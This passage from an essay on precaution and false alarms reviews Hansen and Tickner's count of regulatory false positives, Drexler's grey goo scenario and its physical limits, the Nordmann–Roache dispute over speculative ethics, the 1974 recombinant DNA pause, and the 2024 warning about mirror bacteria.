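Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given the number of people who might have died. This defence works better for making the vaccine than for injecting it. At a meeting in March one adviser suggested stockpiling doses until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the minutes record no real discussion of his idea. By some accounts the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others considered it during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. Their worry was reasonable, since in 1957 the disease had spread faster than the vaccine. But before the vaccinations began, there was evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms. The officials went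 ahead even though they knew of this trial.

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not operate in humans. In 1968 the American authorities withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They were also slow to approve other irradiated foods. An international review in 1981 found such food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner accept this case as a false alarm only for consumers' health, because they could not rule out risks to workers or from terrorists. The fourth case was Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The US Department of Agriculture expected it to ruin much of the harvest again in 1971, so it arranged for farmers to plant extra corn. The blight returned but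 did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

Two of the four cases were forecasts about natural diseases, and only saccharin and irradiation concerned the safety of a product or a technique. Hansen and Tickner found few similarities in how officials came to believe in the four risks.

### Cox's objection

The low count depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the other 84 cases. Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. By his account, they took a company's contamination of its own product, or the lack of a known safe level of exposure, as a sign of a real risk. They also treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as causes. Using such criteria,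 they could have classified a non-existent risk as real, so they might have found few false positives however many there were.

The complaint is easy to understand when the list's real risks include benzene in Perrier water and the flavouring monosodium glutamate. The Perrier bottles certainly contained benzene, evidently because the company contaminated its own product, but that does not establish that anyone who drank the water faced a danger worth acting on. Acid rain is a better candidate for a real risk, since a federal research programme found damage to high-altitude forests in the eastern United States.

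Hansen and his colleagues replied in the same issue. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that sorting the cases involves judgement and that other researchers might arrive at a different number. They say they made their criteria as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases they remain confident that genuine false positives are few. But Cox objected to the criteria, and applying them to 88 cases doesn't answer that objection, because the same criterion could misclassify many of them.

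The largest category was the 32 unresolved cases. If later evidence showed no harm in any of them, and regulators had acted in every one, the false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. This is an extreme assumption, but evidence does accumulate. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, a question Hansen and Tickner had left open.

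Their definition also makes a false positive hard to establish. Showing that a substance does no harm is difficult, and Hansen and Tickner observe that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Once a government has banned a substance, people are no longer exposed to it and scientists have less reason to study it, so a needless ban may remain among the uncertain cases permanently.

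### What the count can measure

The review gives some reason to check the examples when a critic says that regulators keep chasing imaginary dangers. Lists of alleged false alarms have included well-established dangers such as ozone depletion, acid rain and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, even if Cox is right about many of the other entries.

But the share of false alarms on the list can't be taken as the share among precautions in general, because the cases, like the famous dismissals by Rutherford and others, were collected by people looking for mistakes. Nobody writes a book about an unnecessary rule that costs little. To find the general share, somebody would have to take all the precautionary rules of some period, or a random sample of them, and determine how many were needed.

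Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they have no comparable count of missed warnings. The editors of the first volume of *Late lessons* chose its fourteen histories because people had acted too late, so the volume can show that missed warnings happen and can be terrible, but not how often they happen.

The count also leaves out many warnings because it includes only those on which a government acted. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the sense used here. Large studies found no link, yet enough British parents refused the vaccine to lower vaccination rates. Hansen and Tickner classify the claim as an unregulated alarm because health authorities kept recommending the vaccine. That fits their question of whether precaution leads governments to over-regulate,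 but even without regulation, parents who acted on the claim left their children vulnerable to measles.

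## Self-replicating nanomachines and the dispute over speculative ethics

Most of the alleged false alarms in the 2007 review concerned things people were already eating, breathing or using. The fear that tiny machines might copy themselves until they consumed all life on earth was different because no such machine existed, and nobody has built one since.

The idea came from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described what people could do if they learned to build objects molecule by molecule. He called this nanotechnology, though the word now usually means work on materials measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre.

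### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

Drexler's central machine was the molecular assembler, a factory smaller than a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description. A device reads instructions from a tape and turns them into movements of a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which moves them into place, and chemical reactions bond them to the growing structure. Drexler expected assemblers to make virtually anything from common materials without labour. He cited living things as evidence that this could work, since molecular machines already build whales and redwoods.

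To make a useful amount of anything, assemblers would first have to make more assemblers. Drexler estimated that one able to copy itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. If it places a million atoms a second, a copy takes:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds

A thousand seconds is about 17 minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide. If every copy starts replicating immediately, the number of machines after t seconds is 2^(t/1,000). The table shows the descendants of one machine, assuming that its atoms weigh as much as carbon atoms on average.

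| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 106 | 8 × 10³¹ | More than the carbon in all living things could supply |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the earth |

Starting with a million machines instead of one would save only twenty doublings, or five and a half hours. The last row is unrealistic because, as Drexler pointed out, the chemicals feeding the machines would run out long before then. But he also warned of tough, omnivorous replicators that could live outdoors, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

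### Energy, materials, heat and errors

Drexler's calculation describes a machine floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A machine outdoors would have to find and digest its own food. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how much this would slow it down.

Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run such machines, so they would have to consume living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. They might still run short of other elements, such as sulphur, because the designs of the time used much more of it than living matter contains. This could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, to 41,000 seconds per copy, and the 106 doublings in the table would then take 50 days instead of 29 hours. A different design might need less sulphur. Machines released in one place would need about a month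 to spread round the world on the wind, but someone who scattered them over a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery releases about 100 megajoules. Because the population keeps doubling, half of all the building happens in the last doubling. If the machines converted all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter on earth, that doubling would release about 2.5 × 10²³ joules. If it took 1,000 seconds, the machines would give off about 1,400 times the power the earth's surface receives from the sun, and would burn the living matter they were using as raw material. Freitas calculates that machines slow enough to warm the earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish.

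This estimate depends heavily on how much waste heat the machines release, which is uncertain. The time needed is proportional to that heat, so machines that released a thousandth as much could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Drexler thought such efficiency possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

Heat also causes errors. Freitas cites a calculation that a tiny force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% of the time at 1,000 kelvin. Even rare errors matter when a machine has a billion atoms. If one misplaced atom ruins a copy, an arm that misplaces one atom in a billion will make a perfect copy about 37% of the time. If the arm misplaces one in a hundred million, only about one copy in 22,000 will be perfect, and a machine would need more than eight months of continuous work to produce it. Real designs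 could tolerate some errors, but the doubling formula assumes that every copy works.

None of these limits makes grey goo impossible. Freitas concludes that people could detect it early and stop it, but his defences would need nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. His more useful conclusion is that it was "highly unlikely" to start by accident, because a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to design. By contrast, Drexler had written in 1986 that a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

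### Fifteen years, then twenty

In *It's a small, small world*, Regis recounts Drexler's testimony about nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee in Washington on 26 June 1992. Drexler told the senators that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. None had appeared by 2007, but this does not refute him, because he had called an early arrival plausible without saying how probable it was. Still, a listener could easily have taken the remark for a forecast.

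Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more definite. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened human survival. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the resources of a large state, but Joy feared that the new technologies would require mainly knowledge, so small groups could use them. He also feared that anything able to copy itself could turn one mistake or attack into a worldwide disaster. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work.

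Joy doubted that assemblers would arrive soon until he heard of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit. He then thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years. This inference is the weakest step in his argument about nanotechnology, because a molecule can switch a current without being able to build anything. The twenty years ended in 2020 without an assembler. Joy compared his position with that of the atomic scientists, but Szilard could test the essential step of a chain reaction in an afternoon, while nobody knew how to test an assembler.

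John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had left out how societies respond to a technology as it develops. The scenario reached a much larger audience through fiction. University of Toronto Magazine traces Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about swarms of tiny flying robots that attack people, to Drexler's idea.

### Fingers and factories

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could not work. He said a machine would need many tiny fingers to control a chemical reaction atom by atom, and the space would be too small to hold them. He also said the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

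Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Drexler Smalley Debate* reproduces, that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, which would then react. He also accused Smalley of attacking the idea because he feared that warnings about it would endanger research funding. Smalley had indeed urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology. When the two continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children.

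Drexler was right that ruling out one mechanism does not rule out the rest. But his argument from the laws of physics showed at most that assemblers were physically possible, not whether or when anyone could build one. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson likewise writes that Drexler's conclusions are consistent with technology growing at its current rate for several more centuries before reaching the limits Drexler describes.

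Other critics dismissed grey goo too quickly. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* calls the danger imaginary and adds that assemblers could not travel far unless something carried them and would run out of raw material. By Freitas's figures, the wind could carry them round the world in a month, and they would run out of raw material only after consuming a large part of the biosphere. The article's stronger points are that nobody knew how to build an assembler and that governments were not paying anyone to try.

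In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can survive on their own. A desktop factory could make products, including parts for another factory, from purified chemicals that somebody supplies. In the version that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny machines make small blocks, larger machines join the blocks, and so on. If each stage joins about a thousand pieces, ten stages are enough to build a car from molecules.

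A design by the company Zyvex shows how such machines can double in number without becoming dangerous. As Freitas and Merkle explain, one robotic arm builds a second, the two build two more, and so on. But each arm can pick up only prepared parts placed in exactly the right spots, so the doubling stops when the parts or the space run out.

*Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas 2006) lists what a free-living replicator would need: a way to move, a protective shell, complete instructions, a way to digest raw materials, and equipment to build a copy. A desktop factory needs only the instructions and the building equipment, and an engineer would have to add the rest with great difficulty and no commercial benefit. Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought a runaway accident very unlikely. They still considered a deliberately built replicator possible, but worried more about other weapons that cheap,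 precise manufacturing might produce.

Drexler changed his view of how grey goo might happen but did not withdraw his claim about what was physically possible. His 1986 warning had assumed that the machines people wanted for manufacturing would be much like the ones that could escape.

### Particles already on sale

By then, regulators had a different problem. Companies were selling sunscreens and other products containing manufactured nanoparticles, and toxicologists had some evidence that very small particles could harm the lungs.

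In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Rochester exposed rats to titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in particles about 20 and 250 nanometres across. The smaller particles caused more inflammation than the same mass of larger ones. For the same mass, there are about 2,000 times as many of the smaller particles, with 12.5 times the total surface area, and particles react with lung tissue at their surface. A safety limit based only on mass could therefore fail to reflect the difference.

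In 2004 two groups, one at DuPont and one working with NASA, reported that carbon nanotubes put into the windpipes of rats and mice caused granulomas, small knots of inflamed tissue. About 15% of the rats on DuPont's highest dose died because clumps of nanotubes blocked their airways. Another study that year found signs of damage in the brains of fish exposed to carbon-60, the molecule that Smalley had helped to discover. Later work suggested that a solvent used to prepare the carbon-60 might have caused the damage.

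Together, these experiments justified precautions in factories and more research. They could not show how much harm people would suffer, because the animals had received large doses directly into their lungs and few workplaces had measured what workers breathed. Nobody had clearly established that a manufactured nanoparticle had made anyone ill. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. Concern about nanotubes grew later. In 2008 researchers found that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and in 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

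The grey goo scenario may have helped bring these particles to official attention. In 2003 the British press reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, often with pictures of grey goo, and the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report of July 2004 gave little space to self-replicating machines, because the academies found no evidence that anyone would develop them in the foreseeable future. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. They also asked for a research centre costing £5–6 million a year for ten years.

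Public alarm had led to a good inquiry but little laboratory work. The government declined to set up the centre, and in 2007 its own scientific advisers criticised it for having spent only about £600,000 a year on research into the toxicity and health effects of nanomaterials.

The evidence that the dramatic scenarios competed for attention is better in the United States. A law of December 2003 authorised several years of nanotechnology funding and ordered a study of responsible development. The six subjects named for the study included self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence, but not particle toxicity, although other clauses covered environmental concerns in general. The law is not evidence that anyone cancelled a toxicity study to pay for work on replicators, and nobody knows how much money toxicologists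 would have received if Drexler had never written about grey goo.

### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Nordmann, whose ladder ran from the possible to the actual, thought that ethicists were wasting their time on such scenarios. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, takes most of his examples from human enhancement but applies the criticism to nanotechnology as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

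1. A speaker says that if some technology arrives, a certain moral problem will follow.
2. The technology depends on breakthroughs that are at best theoretically possible.
3. The speaker then discusses the problem as though it were bound to arise, so listeners come to accept the technology without any argument for it.
4. Ethical attention is scarce, and whatever people spend on this problem is lost to developments already under way.
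5. People should therefore set such conditionals aside and examine the research and promises of the present.

One of his examples comes from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had helped to found. The center reasons that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, people must prepare for an age of global abundance. Its advice would be the same if success were certain.

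Nordmann also objects that such arguments shift the burden of proof. Someone who wants action on global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that people should consider the possibility that human-level artificial intelligence would exist in 2050, because nobody could assume it would not. Nordmann answers that something does not merit serious attention just because nobody has proved it impossible.

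The first three steps describe a real mistake, but Nordmann's own examples show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. One is human-level AI, which governments and companies can no longer leave to philosophers. He also mocks the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words using brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring it close to natural speech by 2020.

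The minutes do not make clear what "similar" means. If the rate kept rising by the same amount each year, it would reach only about 170 bits, or roughly 20 letters, a minute by 2020. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would pass the speed of speech around 2013. Neither calculation gives 2020 as the date for matching speech, so Nordmann was right to distrust the extrapolation. But in 2023 two research groups reported that paralysed patients had communicated through brain implants at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. These devices decode attempts to speak, which supports his distinction between reading such signals and reading thoughts. Even so, the practical capability came much closer to the forecast than his scorn suggested.

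### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that if ethicists refused to discuss scenarios they considered too speculative, science would progress without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would never begin. In her view, people should direct their attention where it will do the most good, regardless of how speculative a scenario is, which may mean preparing for an unlikely outcome if being unprepared would cause enough harm.

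Nordmann's proposal also seems to need the kind of foresight he distrusts, because excluding remote possibilities requires forecasting which ones are remote. He answers that people can recognise reasonable extrapolations without judging the imagined future, by checking whether the scenario underlies currently funded research.

This test would have worked well for assemblers but badly for the nuclear chain reaction. In the mid-1930s nobody would fund Szilard's search, so by Nordmann's test the atomic bomb would have deserved no attention. Funders decide partly based on what they already think is likely, so a danger that depends on an unexpected discovery may attract no research funding until shortly before it becomes urgent.

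Another reply is that thinking about a risk early takes few resources. Philosophers who stopped writing about assemblers would not take up toxicology instead, and Freitas needed little more than published data and a calculator to estimate the limits on grey goo. But this reply does not justify Joy's proposal to stop whole fields of research, which would have meant losing any medicines and materials those fields later produced.

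The value of early work also depends on how much it can help. Suppose a disaster would cost a trillion dollars, has a 0.1% chance of happening, and would become 1% less likely if somebody studied it now. The study is worth up to:

$1,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = $10 million

The 1% figure is often the hardest to defend, because people who study a machine long before anyone can design it may prepare for the wrong machine. In 1986 Drexler worried about escaped assemblers, but by 2004 he thought nobody would need to build them. A writer can also justify almost any study by imagining a large enough disaster. That is a reason to take Nordmann's warning about scarce attention seriously, even if his rule is too strict.

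A philosopher argues, in a post summarised by the Oxford Martin School, that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. Johnson and Romanis (2023) argue in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may wrongly restrict speculative work. Nordmann would accept much of this, because he has no objection to thought experiments that help people understand themselves, provided nobody presents them as foresight.

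### What each side would have advised in 1990 and 2004

Neither Nordmann nor Roache was writing about this in 1990, so their advice has to be inferred from what they argued later.

In 1990 Nordmann would have told ethicists to ignore assemblers, because no government or company was trying to build one. Following that advice would have harmed nobody so far. He would have directed them to existing research and industry, where factories were already making titanium dioxide and other fine powders in huge quantities. But he also approves of waiting until a problem presents itself, and praises ethicists for waiting until nanoparticle toxicity did. The Rochester experiments were under way around 1990, and anyone who waited for a public controversy would have lost ten years in which to measure what workers were breathing.

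Roache's argument would have supported a small study of assemblers in 1990, since the possible loss was enormous and a few people could do the work. They might have asked what a runaway replicator would need and recommended that engineers never build a replicator that could live on natural materials. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, later wrote similar guidelines. The rule has prevented no disaster so far because there have been no replicators, but it cost very little. Her argument would also have supported research on fine particles, if someone had thought to compare the two. It would have given little support to a ban on nanotechnology, because a ban would have been expensive and nobody could say which research led towards assemblers.

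By 2004, Nordmann and Roache would have agreed on most of the budget, because nanoparticles were on sale, animal experiments had found damage, and toxicologists could do more experiments immediately. Nordmann would have spent nothing on preparing for self-replicating machines, while Roache could have justified paying a few people to keep thinking about them. Phoenix and Drexler's article took only four pages to give engineers a practical reason not to build free-living replicators.

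## Two research pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up whole lines of work because of machines nobody could build. Biologists have twice asked each other to accept narrower limits on research. In 1974, a group called for a pause in a few kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 2024, another group argued that nobody should make bacteria out of mirror-image molecules without strong evidence that they would be safe.

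### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In June 1971 Robert Pollack was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory when he heard about an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might give people cancer. He and a colleague drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). Berg put the experiment aside. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the plan to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory. The plan led to a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in California in 1973.

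By then the technique had become much easier. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had spliced genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, soon helped them do the same with frog genes. Scientists who heard about this work at a conference in June 1973 asked its two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Söll wrote that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The Academy asked Berg to lead a panel.

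In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that their kind did not already have. The other would join the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were asking for limits on their own method. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with hardly any data.

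For a tumour virus to harm anyone in this way, the bacteria carrying its DNA had to leave the laboratory, probably inside a worker, and then survive in the gut or pass their plasmid to bacteria that could. The viral DNA then had to get into human cells in working order and turn them cancerous. Scientists knew in 1974 that bacteria exchange plasmids, since antibiotic resistance was already spreading that way. They also had some reassuring evidence. K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most of them used, had lived in laboratories for fifty years and seemed ill suited to the gut. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 before 1963, and no clear rise in cancer had followed. But nobody had measured how likely the intermediate steps were.

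About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They set out four levels of physical containment. They also wanted scientists to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Most of the postponed work could resume under these conditions, though the delegates continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

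The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. European governments drew up their own rules, and the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments in *E. coli* K-12.

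### Feeding the bacteria to mice

The rules were relaxed partly because researchers had examined the feared sequence of events and tested some of its steps. In 1975 British scientists reported that when volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from the gut within about a week.

An NIH team then tested the step from bacterium to animal. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40, because mice catch it so easily that even a small leak of working virus would show up. They first measured how infectious the viral DNA was without its protein coat. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice by injection. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram of the DNA was typically enough to infect a mouse, but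 mice that ate micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

The team next gave mice living bacteria that carried a complete set of polyoma genes in a plasmid, either by mouth or by injection, and none of the mice became infected. Injected mice sometimes caught the virus from preparations with two copies of the viral genes end to end, but these were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

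Work on plants pointed the same way at first. *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) reported that a plasmid carrying the DNA of this plant virus, copied in bacteria, did not infect test plants. Three years later another group infected turnips with cloned DNA of the same virus after cutting it out of the plasmid. The earlier experiment had shown only that the DNA was harmless while still in the plasmid, but a hasty reader could have concluded that it was harmless in any form.

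These results showed that K-12 carrying a tumour virus was very unlikely to start an epidemic of cancer. They were much less relevant to the experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance, where the feared harm did not depend on viral DNA entering an animal cell. They also provided little evidence about bacteria better adapted to the gut than K-12.

### False alarm, cheap precaution or wrong question

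James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that the danger was imaginary and campaigned against the guidelines. He was probably right about the experiment that first worried Pollack. But the signatories had claimed only that the danger was possible and untested, and the mouse experiments that later supported Watson had not been done when they wrote the letter.

Defenders of the pause can answer that it disrupted little research and was easy to undo. The general request to wait lasted seven months and covered only some of the work. The rules that followed were more of a burden. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination spoiled it. Genentech made human insulin in bacteria that same year using a chemically built gene, and patients could get the product from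 1982. So the rules seem to have delayed medicine only slightly, partly because a gap in them left chemically built genes unrestricted.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work in 1976 and then regulated it. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules of this kind enabled the biotechnology industry around Boston and did not hinder research. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. It is hard to know how many would have come without the rules, since the universities were already there, but the rules evidently did not keep the industry away.

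Other historians think the scientists at Asilomar asked too narrow a question. The scientists concentrated on laboratory accidents, the part of the problem they knew how to control. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, much of the American public saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning human beings, a fear left over from the debates of the 1960s. The organisers kept that subject and weapons off the agenda.

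*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the meeting alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly building a programme to apply the new genetics to weapons. Containment rules protect against careless scientists and could not prevent a deliberate weapons programme. The focus on containment also left out the intentional release of organisms. When an American company wanted to spray engineered bacteria on strawberry plants in the 1980s, courts and agencies argued for years about who should decide.

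Ownership was also absent from the discussion. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the pause was still in force, and in 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech. Yi traces how the same work went from a question of public health to one of commerce. People with a stake in the method therefore decided what the debate would cover. This does not make the scientists' worry about safety a pretence, since the pause held up some of their own experiments. The narrow agenda also allowed the meeting to reach agreement in four days, which would not have happened if it had covered weapons, patents and human nature. Leaving out weapons was the most serious omission, because somebody was already trying to cause that harm.

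### When nothing happens

No epidemic came from recombinant DNA. Pollack and Cobb credit Asilomar with clear measures that made the technique safe to use, while Watson would have said that it was safe all along. We would expect no epidemic if either view were right, so the lack of one cannot alone show which is correct.

Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that some type of experiment would cause an outbreak if it were allowed. Regulators forbid it, everyone obeys, and ten years pass without an outbreak. Because nobody did the experiment, it would have caused no outbreak whether or not it was dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

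Now suppose that the regulators lift the ban, and that a real danger would have an 80% chance of producing a noticeable outbreak in the next ten years. If none comes, the estimate should fall:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%

If a precaution works perfectly, we can therefore learn whether it was needed only as people relax it. With recombinant DNA, precautions were relaxed, and after 1980 thousands of laboratories used K-12 with little more than ordinary care. No outbreak followed, which is good evidence against the risk of an epidemic. It is weaker evidence against a small rise in cancer among laboratory workers, because such a rise would take decades to appear and be hard to tell from chance.

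Researchers have other ways to tell a false alarm from an averted harm. They can test the feared mechanism under containment, as the NIH team did. They can look at places where the precaution was weaker, or at laboratories that broke the rules, though a few breaches prove little if the danger is rare. They can also look for cases in which a similar exposure has already happened naturally or by mistake, as with the contaminated polio vaccine.

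By these tests, the warning about tumour viruses in K-12 was very probably a false alarm in the sense used here, but we can't say that of every warning in the 1974 letter. American rules still require special approval for making certain germs resistant to the drugs doctors use against them, and for cloning the most powerful toxins. Because those precautions are still in place, the uneventful years since 1975 are little evidence of what would have happened without them.

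### Life through the looking glass

The second pause concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that have the same parts but, like left and right gloves, cannot be turned to match. Chemists call this property chirality, from the Greek for hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed.

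Handedness matters because most of what happens in a cell depends on molecules fitting together. The body can use right-handed glucose as food, but it can't digest left-handed glucose, even though it tastes sweet. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that someone once patented left-handed glucose as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to make. Mirror molecules work well with each other, so a bacterium made entirely of them should live and divide as an ordinary one does, given food it could use.

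Some biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes George Church and Ed Regis's enthusiasm for the idea in their book *Regenesis* (2012). Natural viruses could not infect mirror cells, so manufacturers might use the cells without losing a batch to infection. Scientists might also learn why life has one handedness and not the other. Supporters expected mirror life to be safely isolated because it would hardly interact with ordinary life.

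In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists drew the opposite conclusion from the same property, arguing that a cell which nothing can infect or digest might be impossible to get rid of. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Church signed it, as did Kate Adamala, who had previously worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

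People who give up their own research goal are not exaggerating a danger to promote their work, which adds some weight to their warning, though less than it may seem. Experts who read the same analysis and were not convinced would not have signed, so we cannot tell from the list of names what share of informed people the analysis persuades.

### Four links

Adamala and colleagues' argument has four main links, and each rests on the mismatch between mirror molecules and ordinary ones.

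Mirror bacteria would first have to survive outside the laboratory. Most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them, but some simple nutrients with no handedness occur in soil, water and the bodies of animals. The bacteria would probably grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria but not starve.

Mirror bacteria would then have to escape the immune system. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body normally clears them. It recognises them by the shape of their molecules, and it has to cut their proteins into pieces before it can mount a full response. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. If the defences failed, even a bacterium with no special means of causing disease could harm its host by multiplying. Plants and other animals also rely on recognising molecules by shape, so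 the same mirror bacterium might infect many species.

In the wild, ordinary bacteria die mostly because viruses infect them or tiny predators eat them. Viruses could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and the predators would struggle to digest one. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply even if they had less food than ordinary bacteria.

The last step in the argument is that animals, travellers and water would carry the bacteria to new places, where they would evolve. Adamala and colleagues think that drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could apply them to whole ecosystems.

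The signatories' wording fits the distinctions between possible, plausible and probable fairly well. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and they were "deeply concerned about the plausibility of widespread harm". They did not put a probability on that harm. According to IFLScience, Michael Kay, one of the signatories, said that they lacked the information for a definite estimate.

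The conjunction rule is a reason to doubt a story with four links. If each link had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But these links are not independent, because most of them result from the bacteria's reversed molecules. In the extreme case, where all four hold or fail together, the chance would be 50%. Multiplying the estimates as if the links were independent could therefore greatly understate the danger.

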